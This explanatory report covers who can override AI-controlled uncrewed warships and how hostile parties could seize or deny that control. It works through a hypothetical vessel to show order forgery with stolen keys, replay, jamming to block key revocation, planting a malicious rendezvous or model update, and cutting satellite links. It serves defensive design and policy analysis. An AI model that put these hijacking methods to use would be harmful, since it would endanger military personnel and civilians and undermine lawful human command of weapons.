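# Override authority over AI-controlled warships: how a hostile party could take control, and how to prevent it

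## How an AI-run warship is controlled and what override authority means

Several navies now send vessels to sea with no crew aboard. Software on these uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) runs the engines, steers, avoids other traffic and, in some designs, helps find and attack targets. On crewed warships, similar software mostly advises the people on board. When software runs the ship, it matters who can overrule it, because an enemy who gains that ability can stop the ship, send it somewhere else or turn it against its own side.

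Override authority is the power to make a ship's AI set aside its current orders or judgement and either stop or do something else. A holder is any person, organisation or device able to use that power, whether or not they are entitled to. A hostile party is a holder who uses it against the ship's lawful command. The term "AI core", meaning the software and computers that make a ship's decisions, comes from science fiction, where one machine usually runs the whole ship. Real ships have several linked systems, and someone who can override one cannot necessarily override the others.

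### The layers of control

The lowest level of control runs the ship's machinery, which includes the engines, generators, pumps, fuel and steering gear. Engineers on a crewed ship can fix a clogged filter by hand, but an uncrewed ship needs machinery that keeps running without them. USNI News' *Navy to Expand Land-Based Testing for Unmanned Vessels* (2021) reported that the US Congress had slowed plans for a large missile-armed USV, and that members worried nobody had proved such machinery could run on its own for weeks or months. The American contractor Leidos designed its 42-metre Seahawk with this problem in mind. An executive quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* described mechanical and electrical systems configured to run for months without maintenance or a crew. People still go aboard occasionally, and Barrett (2026)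 reported in *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling* that they must do so to refuel the Seahawk at sea.

On the Seahawk and its older sister Sea Hunter, the Leidos Autonomous Vessel Architecture (LAVA) handles navigation and collision avoidance, in a layer above the machinery controls. According to Leidos (2026), LAVA follows the international rules for preventing collisions, steers around "keep-out zones" marked by operators, switches to another communications path when one fails, and follows ordered waypoints without GPS. Sea Hunter sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego in 2026.

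The mission planning layer sets the ship's goals, such as which area to search, which contact to follow and when to go home. Companies are extending this layer from single ships to groups. Leidos (2026) and the software firm Havoc planned a trial for the last quarter of 2026 in which uncrewed boats and aircraft would operate under a single autonomy system.

Sensor fusion combines radar, camera, sonar and radio data into one picture, and target recognition identifies the objects in it. Recognition models can be changed during a mission. With a sonar system that Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated on Navy helicopters, operators label an unfamiliar sound, retrain the model in under five minutes and send a small update to the aircraft in flight.

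A separate system with its own operator often controls weapons release. At the RIMPAC naval exercise in 2026, a Saildrone Surveyor, a large uncrewed vessel, launched two missiles. Lockheed Martin (2026), which partnered with Saildrone and supplied the launcher, describes the Navy fire-control system as remotely operated. A boat can therefore navigate by itself while a person elsewhere operates the launcher.

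### Remote control, supervision and full autonomy

Under remote control, an operator off the ship steers it or works its equipment. Under supervised autonomy, the software acts while a person watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, the software acts without further human input. These terms fit individual layers of control better than whole ships, since one ship can navigate with full autonomy while a remote operator controls its weapons.

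The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, gives exact definitions for weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let the operator intervene and stop an engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that academic writers use human "in the loop" for roughly the semi-autonomous case and "on the loop" for the supervised one.

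This difference matters when communications fail. If an operator must select each target, losing the link before that selection prevents an attack. If the operator only has a veto, losing the link removes it, and the attack may go ahead unless the designers have provided otherwise. A ship's fallback behaviour is what it does when it loses contact or distrusts its orders. Under supervised autonomy, this behaviour can determine whether an attack goes ahead when the operator can't veto it.

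A weapon's category depends on how it must be operated as well as on what it can technically do. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out the whole mission cycle by itself, but its design and operating procedure require an operator to make the final decision to attack. The US Navy is applying a similar idea to ships. Its February 2026 Fighting Instructions provide for "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which define what a crewed or uncrewed unit may do independently, according to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026). If such a level is a software setting, anyone who can change the setting can change how much the ship does without human approval.

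A practical reason for navies to move away from remote control is that every operator who sails with an uncrewed system needs a bunk, food and support. MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* describes the old pattern as one system with many joysticks and many operators. With greater autonomy, fewer people supervise more vessels.

AI has a smaller role on crewed ships. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Naval Capability Development* (Ljulj, Štambuk and Slapničar) reviews uses such as faster threat detection, maintenance forecasts and decision support. An officer can ignore bad advice from these systems. An uncrewed ship lacks that check, so a bad output can go straight to the rudder.

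### What was at sea in late 2026

On 14 October 2026 the acting US Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts had deployed with a large USV, a first for an American carrier strike group. The Navy did not identify the vessel or its payload, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, but there is little doubt that the vessel is the Seahawk. *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (Fletcher, 2026) reported that a Navy captain had said in January that the Seahawk would join a carrier strike group. Leidos placed it with the Roosevelt group in September, and a person familiar with the ship identified it in *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times. That report dates the group's departure from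 San Diego to late September, while The Maritime Executive dates it to 8 October.

It is less clear whether the Seahawk carries weapons. When the Navy received it in 2021, it was unarmed and had surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not disclosed what the ship carries now. Cao's comment, "Imagine having more guns out there", is better evidence of what the Navy wants in future than of how the Seahawk is equipped.

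LAVA has spread beyond the Seahawk. Leidos has tested it on ten different ships and is looking for foreign military customers, a company vice president told ExecutiveBiz (2026). The vice president was confident that LAVA could go on any hull and deliver both "the machinery and the autonomy control", which would put the two lowest layers in one supplier's product. In May the U.S. Navy (2026) selected Leidos and six competitors for sea tests of medium-sized USVs. The fleet aims to have 36 such vessels by the end of fiscal year 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz.

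Small boats are far more numerous. The US Navy went from four small USVs to hundreds during 2025, according to Fletcher. In the war with Iran, a five-metre speedboat called the GARC had logged more than 450 hours of patrols by late March 2026, according to Military Times' *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (2026). Another type, the Corsair, helped recover two American service members in June. In July, three Corsairs struck a maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base. US Central Command called the strike the first American use of sea drones in combat.

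Ukraine set an early example by using explosive-laden speedboats to do significant damage to Russia's Black Sea Fleet. In Europe, the Spanish shipbuilder Navantia has planned a 75-metre autonomous vessel, according to Shephard, and a 12-metre British uncrewed submarine has fired a heavy American torpedo, according to OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos*. Ljulj and colleagues note that China's armed forces regard AI as central to becoming a world-class military by mid-century, though this ambition doesn't show how many AI-run ships China has.

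### Why ships have an override at all

Uncrewed vessels sometimes fail. One GARC hit another boat at speed during a military test, and another became inoperable in a test in the Middle East in early 2026. It is unclear whether software caused either failure. In September Iran said it had captured an American underwater vehicle that had malfunctioned during a survey. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. This is especially worrying for overrides, because an operator who is not watching will probably not notice when to intervene.

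The other reason is that law and military doctrine require human command. The Department of Defense directive requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires that operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Just Security notes that "appropriate" has no agreed definition and that the US government has called the vagueness deliberate, since the right level of judgment depends on the setting. A 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

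The directive also defines "failure" to include jamming, spoofing, enemy cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain, as well as ordinary malfunctions. It calls for protection against tampering in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could do. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not have covered the Seahawk as delivered in 2021, even though a hostile party could have used the 145-ton ship to ram something.

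### Four powers that "override" lumps together

The Dunlin is an imaginary 40-metre uncrewed surface vessel (USV) with diesel engines, radar, cameras, a sonar and a launcher holding four missiles. A destroyer 20 kilometres away commands it by radio, and a station ashore can take over through a commercial satellite. These radio and satellite paths are its command links. The Dunlin has orders to patrol a rectangle of sea for ten days, stay out of a zone along a neutral country's coast, and hold fire until an operator has approved the individual target. If it receives nothing over either link for thirty minutes, it locks the launcher, sails to a rendezvous point and waits there.

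Stopping the Dunlin means cancelling what it is doing, which can mean halting the engines, breaking off the patrol, locking the launcher or shutting down the software. These actions have different effects. An officer who sees the ship closing on a fishing boat wants to slow it without switching off collision avoidance. A hostile party may only need to halt the ship, because a drifting ship is easier to seize. Two Iranian boats tried to seize an American Saildrone in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, and US forces destroyed the boats, according to Military Times.

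Redirecting the Dunlin means giving it a new course, area or task within its existing limits. The destroyer might send it north to look at an unknown contact, and a hostile party might do the same to open a gap in the patrol line. The limits still apply to a false order, so the navigation software should refuse one that contains a waypoint in neutral waters. Approving a target is also a redirection, but of the weapons layer, and on the Dunlin the power to steer does not include the power to approve targets.

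Reconfiguring the ship means changing the limits and permissions themselves. Fleet command might shrink the keep-out zone after the neutral country agrees to a transit corridor. A hostile party with the same power could delete the zone, drop the rule on approving targets or remove the destroyer from the list of stations that can command the ship. It could also move the rendezvous point into an enemy harbour and then jam the links. After thirty minutes without a link, the Dunlin would sail there by itself, even though all its systems were working as specified.

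Replacing means installing new software or a new trained model, a power also called update authority. The supplier might use it to correct a steering fault. A hostile party could install a sonar model that ignores one class of submarine, and the change would persist through later changes of watch. Replacement can include the other three powers, because the stop command, the route and the limits are all software on most of the Dunlin. The exception would be a separate device that updates cannot reach, such as a physical lock on the launcher. Forbidding quick updates would be difficult, because the Department of Defense directive requires proof, before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, that its operators can have it reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive also requires appropriate testing of later changes.

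The four are ordered roughly from narrowest to widest, but a wider one does not always do more damage. A halt during a missile attack could do more damage than a malicious update that engineers find in port.

### Who can hold these powers

The Dunlin has six kinds of possible holder. The division of powers below is one plausible arrangement, and real navies will differ.

| Holder | Route to the ship | Powers over the Dunlin |
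|---|---|---|
| Ship's officer (on the destroyer, since the Dunlin has no crew) | Radio | Stop, redirect, approve targets |
| Shore station | Satellite | Stop and redirect when the destroyer hands over or is lost |
| Fleet command | Through the destroyer or the shore station | Reconfigure; decide which station has control |
| Communications provider | Owns or runs the satellite link | No orders of its own, but can cut or delay everyone else's |
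| Software supplier | Update files, in port or over a link | Replace |
| Intruder | Any route above, or a visit to the ship | Whatever the captured route allows |

The communications provider's power over the ship is easy to overlook. Even if it cannot read or forge orders, it can cut the satellite link while the destroyer is out of radio range, and the Dunlin will then break off its patrol and head for the rendezvous point. The provider can therefore redirect the ship once, to a place that someone else chose. A hostile party can also be an insider, such as a disloyal officer or a supplier under pressure from a foreign government, who already has a legitimate route to controlling the ship.

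The list of holders can change during a mission. Shephard raises the case in which the ship controlling the uncrewed vessels is lost. The Dunlin's shore station would then take over, if the satellite link works and the Dunlin accepts the new controller. The upper end of the American chain of command is also unsettled. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December on guidance for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The new command could add a holder or move powers between existing ones. Under any arrangement, two holders may at some point send the Dunlin contradictory orders. The ship then needs a rule for which to obey and a way to check whether each order came from the station named in it.

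## Proving who gave an order: keys, signatures and handover of control

The Dunlin receives its orders by radio, and anyone with a suitable transmitter can send it a signal. No officer is aboard to recognise a colleague's voice or notice that an instruction is odd, so the ship's software uses cryptography to check whether an order came from a station authorised to give it.

### One order, from the shore station to the ship

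Suppose the destroyer has handed control of the Dunlin to the shore station, and the watch officer there wants the Dunlin to look at an unknown contact to the north. The officer enters a waypoint, and the station's software composes a short message containing the names of the ship and the station, the task, a serial number and an expiry time.

The station then signs the message with a digital signature. This requires a private key, which is a number the station keeps secret, and a public key, which is a linked number that anyone may have. The software condenses the message into a short number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character of the message. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The Dunlin can check the signature with the public key, which is not enough on its own to make one.

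A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows why. The primes 3 and 11 are multiplied to get 33. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash of the order is 4, the station raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The Dunlin raises 16 to the power 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone changes the order and its hash becomes 5, the check fails. A forger needs the private key, and the obvious way to calculate it is to split 33 into 3 and 11. That is easy for 33, but nobody has publicly shown how to do it for the 617-digit numbers common in real use.

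Next, the station encrypts the signed message with a session key, a temporary secret that it shares with the ship for one connection. The signature shows where the order came from, but a navy also needs encryption because an eavesdropper who can't forge orders could still read unencrypted ones and learn where the ship is going.

When the message arrives by satellite, the Dunlin decrypts it and checks the signature. It then has to check that the order is new, because a hostile party can record a valid order and retransmit it later, even without being able to read it. If the shore station told the ship to halt on Tuesday to let a ferry pass, a recording of that order would still carry a valid signature on Friday. To do this check, the Dunlin stores the highest serial number it has accepted and rejects any order whose number is not higher.

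Serial numbers don't help if a hostile party records an order while blocking it from the ship, then transmits the recording hours later, before any newer order has arrived. The expiry time guards against this, provided the ship's clock is right. Many clocks at sea take their time from navigation satellites, whose signals an enemy can imitate. Alternatively, the ship can send the station a random number to include in the signed order. This needs no clock but requires a two-way link.

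Finally, the software checks whether the sender is allowed to give the order. The shore station may redirect the Dunlin but may not approve targets, so the software would reject an attack order from it even if the signature were valid. The navigation software also compares the waypoint with the keep-out zone. If the order passes every check, the ship turns north and sends back a signed report. It should also send a signed report when it refuses an order, because otherwise the officer can't tell a refused order from a lost one.

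### Chains of trust and what a thief gains

The Dunlin needs to know which public key belongs to the shore station. Navies and companies use certificates for this, because a list of keys installed at the shipyard would go out of date whenever the navy opened a station or changed a key. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder until a certain date, and it can list what that holder may do.

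On the Dunlin, fleet command signs the shore station's certificate, and fleet command's own certificate is signed with the root key. The ship needs to carry only the public half of the root key. For each order, the ship's software checks the order's signature against the station's key, the station's certificate against fleet command's key, and fleet command's certificate against the root key. Software updates have a similar chain, which starts from a hardware root of trust, a component that checks the signature on the ship's basic software before letting it run.

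Each private or secret key is worth something different to a thief.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do to the Dunlin | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | Read the traffic on one connection | The connection closes and the next one uses a new key |
| Command key (the shore station's private key) | Stop or redirect the ship, within its limits, while the shore station has control | The certificate expires, or the ship learns that fleet command has cancelled it |
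| Software-signing key | Make altered software or an altered model pass as genuine | Engineers change the key and reinstall clean software |
| Root key | Create false stations, or a false fleet command, with any permissions | Someone replaces the root on the ship |

To use a stolen command key, a thief also needs a transmitter in range or access to the satellite link. To use a stolen software-signing key, the thief needs a way to deliver the update file. If the navy uses the same root key for orders and software, whoever steals it can forge both.

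A party that captured the Dunlin could send fleet command false reports that all is well, but could not give orders to other ships. The ship carries its own private key for signing reports, but the keys it uses to check orders are public and cannot sign them. This protection disappears if both ends of a link use the same secret key to prove their identity, because a key that can check an order can then also forge one. The damage is greater if several ships share that key.

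### Why a hostile order can look lawful

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key, but not who used it or why. A thief may have copied the key. An intruder may have broken into the station's computer and used it to sign an order without extracting the key from its secure hardware. The officer on watch may be disloyal or acting under threat. The Dunlin receives the same bits in each case, so its checks give the same result.

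A hostile party could also calculate the private key from the public one if the mathematics behind the signature method turned out to be weak. The US Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) says that an enemy whose quantum computer did this could impersonate legitimate users, take control of American systems and turn them against their owners. It also warns that the enemy could use forged signatures to install malware on weapon systems, and that this malware might be undetectable.

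Better signatures can't protect against a genuine key in the wrong hands. The remaining defenses are checks that don't depend on that key, such as the keep-out zone, a physical lock on the launcher, or quorum approval, which requires several separate key holders to authorize an order.

### Cancelling a key when the ship is out of contact

Suppose that on the second day of the Dunlin's ten-day patrol, fleet command learns that someone has copied the shore station's command key. Fleet command signs a cancellation notice and gives the station a new key and certificate. Cancelling the old key might take minutes on an office network, but it can take longer at sea because the notice has to reach the ship. Until it does, the Dunlin will go on accepting the stolen key.

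A thief who can jam the ship's normal links and transmit from nearby can block the notice, so that the Dunlin receives only the thief's messages. The ship's fallback behaviour may not help, because the thief's correctly signed messages count as contact and keep resetting the thirty-minute timer. A safer rule would reset the timer only on a fresh message from fleet command, signed with a key that the station doesn't hold.

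Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key even if the ship never receives notice that the key has been cancelled. If the station's certificate covers the whole patrol, a thief who copies the key on day two may have eight days to use it. If the certificate lasts one day, the thief has at most a day, but the ship must receive a new certificate daily. If a storm, a satellite fault or enemy jamming cut off contact for longer than that, the Dunlin would refuse lawful orders too. A navy that expects heavy jamming will want longer-lasting certificates, although jamming also makes a stolen key harder to cancel.

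A stolen root key is harder to deal with because the thief can also sign notices with it, so a notice signed with that key doesn't prove who sent it. The shipyard can install a second root key in advance and store its private half elsewhere, or engineers can visit the ship to replace the key, which on some equipment means changing hardware. In press material, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warns that hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

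### Passing control between stations

Authentication shows that a station is genuine, but a ship may have several genuine stations and must also identify which one is in control. NATO's Standardization Agreement 4586 (STANAG 4586), written for uncrewed aircraft, divides control into five levels. At level 1, a station receives the aircraft's sensor data through another station, and at level 2 it receives the data directly. Level 3 adds control of the sensors and other payload. Level 4 covers control of the aircraft itself except for launch and recovery, which level 5 adds.

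The scheme carries over to boats fairly well. One American control system was designed for aircraft that follow the standard, but in December 2004 a laptop version of it controlled two drones over Arizona and an uncrewed boat on Chesapeake Bay at the same time. On the Dunlin, level 3 would cover pointing the cameras, level 4 steering at sea, and level 5 taking the ship in and out of port as well. The levels fit weapons less well because none is specific to them. If a navy treated the launcher as ordinary payload, anyone allowed to point a camera would also have some control over missiles. The levels also don't cover changing the ship's limits or replacing its software.

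The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture standardises the interfaces between software components on uncrewed vessels, so that components from different suppliers can work together. The component that records who has control may therefore come from a different supplier than the component that steers the vessel.

In a normal handover, the shore station requests control, the destroyer agrees to release it, and the Dunlin updates its record of who is in charge and sends both a confirmation. If the destroyer stops watching before the Dunlin confirms the change, nobody is supervising the Dunlin. If the shore station sends orders too early, the Dunlin will reject them.

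Two stations can still both claim control in good faith. Say the destroyer's radio fails and fleet command gives control of the Dunlin to the shore station. An hour later the radio works again, and the destroyer's crew, who have not heard about the change, order the ship south while the shore station is sending it north. Both orders have valid signatures. If the ship always obeyed the latest order, it would keep turning back and forth.

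A better rule is for fleet command to number each grant of control. If the destroyer held control under grant 7 and the shore station now holds it under grant 8, the Dunlin rejects any order that cites grant 7 and reports the current number. This works only if a single authority issues the numbers. If both fleet command and the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could grant control of the same ship, each might issue a grant 8 to a different station.

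Handover is harder when the controlling ship is lost, the case Shephard raised, because a sunken destroyer can't approve it. If the Dunlin automatically accepted the shore station's control after a period of silence from the destroyer, an enemy who had stolen the shore station's key could take control by jamming the destroyer's radio, since the Dunlin can't distinguish a sunken destroyer from a jammed one. Requiring a signed grant from fleet command would prevent this, but the handover would then depend on the satellite link when the fleet is under attack.

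Fleet command should also cancel the destroyer's certificate when it transfers control, in case the enemy has captured the ship rather than sunk it. Only the destroyer could approve the Dunlin's targets, so after that the Dunlin can't fire until fleet command authorizes someone else to approve them. Some commanders would consider this a sensible precaution and others a serious weakness in the middle of a battle.

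### The cryptography findings of December 2026

All of this assumes that nobody can calculate a private key from a public one. On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had told the US government of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement the same day, ONCD, NSA and CISA, three US agencies responsible for cyber security, said the advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

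On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the discovery behind the warning concerned algorithms in use now (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called it new and valid. Early coverage had connected the warning with Anthropic's research on different algorithms, published on 30 November. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the NSA's push followed from that research, which examined the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main post-quantum standards.

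On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed this in a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the November papers and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

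The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Whitehouse also declined to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. None of the public statements covers how much computing power an attacker would need, or whether the attacker could read messages, forge signatures or both. Reading a ship's messages would expose its plans, but forging signatures could give an enemy control of the ship.

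The official advice to move to post-quantum standards would help only if the weaknesses lie in the methods those standards replace. According to an NSA question-and-answer document, these are mainly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which systems use both to sign messages and to agree on session keys. A weakness in one of those families is therefore plausible, but this is an inference that nobody involved has confirmed.

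Nobody has named any naval system as affected, either. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that national security systems include military command and control and weapons equipment, so the NSA's call covers naval systems in general. But many military links use special government-certified devices, and a flaw in internet cryptography may not affect them. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said it would remain "the domain of national security". That should be less reassuring to navies than to bank customers, because navies' likely opponents are states.

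The companies' decision to withhold details delays adversaries, though perhaps not for long. They argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about this.

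### Ships that will outlast their cryptography

A ship that enters service in 2027 may still be sailing in the 2050s. Security agencies have long warned that spies can collect encrypted messages today and read them once they have a better way to break the encryption. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA now also warns of "trust now, exploit later". This second danger is greater for override authority, because old patrol orders lose most of their value with time, but anyone who can break a 2027 root key in 2045 can take control of a ship that still trusts it.

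Otto notes that new American national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The Department of War requires all its systems to support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 or leave service, and to use it by the end of 2031, though it allows exceptions. Its plan covers data links, key management and uncrewed systems. The department's November 2025 memo, *Preparing for Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography*, had already called for an inventory of all cryptography in use, including on weapons and uncrewed systems.

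Meeting these dates will be difficult. Fleet command would need new roots and certificate authorities before it could issue new certificates or re-sign the Dunlin's software. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that such steps must happen in sequence and could take months to years, and that only 16 post-quantum products had the relevant US certification as of September. The institute, a Washington think tank, called the NSA's urgency "slightly alarmist", but that was before the British confirmation and the companies' joint statement. It still seems right that rushing new algorithms onto equipment that can't handle them is likely to cause failures.

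Long signatures could delay urgent orders sent over old radio links. A signature made with ML-DSA-87, the version on the US list for national security systems, is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. On a long-range radio carrying 2,400 bits per second, the ML-DSA-87 signature alone takes about 15 seconds to send, while the elliptic-curve signature takes about a third of a second. A 15-second delay is tolerable for an order to change patrol area, but not for an order to stop before a collision.

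The new standards may need replacing too. In slides from March, Stern (2026) said that no major revisions to the US list were likely during the transition. After the November research, Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run, although the attack does not break either in practice. As a partial fallback, the list includes two other methods for signing software updates, LMS and XMSS, which depend on hash functions and not on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Each LMS or XMSS key can be used for only a limited number of signatures, so these methods suit occasional updates better than a constant flow of orders.

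For a shipbuilder, the ability to change algorithms matters more than choosing the best one today. The British NCSC's blog post *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. The NSA asks buyers to make sure that equipment has enough spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. On a ship, the root of trust must also be placed where engineers can replace it during a routine port visit, but an intruder who gets aboard may then be able to replace it too.

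Adding a new algorithm doesn't protect a ship that still accepts the old one, since an attacker can forge the old kind of signature. The Department of War therefore counts a system as quantum-resistant only once it has stopped using the vulnerable methods. Navies that operate with allies may find dropping the old methods the hardest step. If an allied destroyer that still uses the old signatures needs to be able to take control of the Dunlin, the Dunlin has to keep accepting them.

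## Control through satellite links and navigation signals

The Dunlin checks the signature on every order, but a party that can't sign orders can still control the ship by cutting, rationing or imitating the outside radio signals it needs to receive orders and work out its position. The result may be denial, where the ship stops doing its job, or direction, where it goes where the attacker wants. Denial has happened repeatedly, both by accident and by design. The clearest public demonstration of direction is still a 2013 experiment that researchers ran with the captain's consent.

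### Losing the link

In August 2025 the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California when Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, failed worldwide. About two dozen boats lost contact and bobbed in the water for almost an hour. MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) describes the incident from internal Navy documents that Reuters reviewed. Reuters did not attribute the outage to an attack, but an enemy able to cause such an outage would have stopped the boats in the same way. The incident was purely a denial of control, since nobody steered the boats while they were cut off.

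A link can also fail because too many vehicles share it. During tests of boats and aerial drones in April 2025, Navy officials found that Starlink could not reliably hold a solid connection because controlling several systems at once used so much data. In their safety report, they also faulted radios made by Silvus and a network system from the satellite company Viasat, so replacing Starlink alone would not have fixed all the problems. Whoever allocates capacity on such a link partly controls how many boats a navy can supervise. A provider that halved the Dunlin's share might leave enough for a short stop order but too little for the video an operator needs to approve a target.

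The Navy has reasons to accept this dependence. Starlink is cheap, and its nearly 10,000 satellites make the network hard for an enemy to disable. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that these benefits outweigh the risk of an outage during an operation. The Pentagon's chief information officer said the department uses several resilient systems. However, a navy that chooses Starlink to resist enemy jamming gives the company the power to cut off its ships' communications.

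### Refusal by the provider

The best-known refusal concerns a Ukrainian sea drone attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea in 2022. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast during the attack (quoted in Snopes, 2023). Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there. Isaacson then withdrew the claim. He first wrote that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed they had coverage all the way to Crimea, and a day later he accepted that he had been wrong to think Musk first decided on the policy of denying coverage on the night of the attack (Fortune, 2023).

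The Washington Post also corrected the extract it had printed. According to the correction, which The Daily Wire reproduced, Musk had "already disabled" the coverage before the attack and refused a Ukrainian request to activate it. Musk's version and the Post's still differ on whether coverage near Crimea was ever on, but in both the restriction was in place before the attack. The Ukrainian newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, however, cited eyewitnesses who said that Musk blocked coverage during the attack, as Euromaidan Press' *UP* reported. The corrected version is better supported because the writer who made the original claim has retracted it, though he relied heavily on conversations with Musk.

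In the corrected account, SpaceX denied the Ukrainians a link but did not direct their boats. A coverage boundary still works somewhat like a keep-out zone set by the provider, except that a ship can cross it and loses contact when it does. The ship's owners may not have known the boundary was there.

Two other disputes suggest that Crimea was not an isolated case. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had unexpectedly switched off access for Ukrainian troops trying to retake territory. In 2024 Mike Gallagher, then a member of the US Congress, wrote to Musk about concerns that SpaceX was withholding service from American personnel in Taiwan, which SpaceX disputed.

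Providers also have trouble denying service to hostile users. In June 2026 Ukrainian forces destroyed a group of Russian drone boats off the Odesa region. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote that every boat carried an illicit Starlink terminal, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Drone Boats Fitted With Illicit Starlink Terminals*. Since February SpaceX had been registering Ukrainian terminals to individual government ID numbers and refusing service to all other terminals in the region. Some Russian units responded by paying Ukrainian civilians to register terminals for them, so a registration doesn't show who is using the terminal. If Beskrestnov is right, the rule had not kept Starlink off Russian boats after about four months.

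Both countries are now experimenting with boats that trail a fibre-optic cable. If engineers can make the cable work over long distances, the boats would not need radio near the target, and the enemy would have much less chance to jam the link.

### Misuse of the provider's management system

A satellite company has to configure, repair and disconnect its customers' terminals remotely. An intruder who gets into the system it uses for this gains much of the company's control over their links.

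An intruder attacked KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by Viasat, on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Viasat, the intruder got in through a badly configured remote-access device, moved through the trusted part of the network to the section operators use to run it, and sent legitimate management commands to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory, knocking tens of thousands of them offline in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Viasat found no sign that the intruder had tampered with the satellite or the normal process for updating modem software.

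A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the time it published its account, because that was often the quickest way to get a customer back online. An uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to reset or replace a modem, so the same damage could cut off the Dunlin's satellite link until someone reached the ship by boat. The KA-SAT attack did not affect Viasat's government customers or its directly managed mobile customers, so it is not evidence of an attack on ships.

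In March 2025 a group called Lab Dookhtegan said it had disabled communications on 116 Iranian ships, 50 belonging to the National Iranian Tanker Company and 66 to the Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines. The group predicted that repairs would take weeks, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cyber Hackers Claim to Have Disabled Iranian Ship Communications*. In August it claimed to have done the same to another 39 tankers and 25 cargo ships. It told Iran International that it had gone through Fanava, an Iranian satellite communications provider, and gained full control of the operating systems on the ships' terminals.

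All these numbers come from the attackers. The Maritime Executive noted that neither shipping company acknowledged any effect on its operations after the August claim. Accounts differ on what the group broke. Iran International describes a program called Falcon as the software controlling the ships' communications, while The Maritime Executive calls it a cybersecurity system. If the claims are true, the attackers cut off communications on ships whose crews could still steer them, so the same attack would affect an uncrewed ship more.

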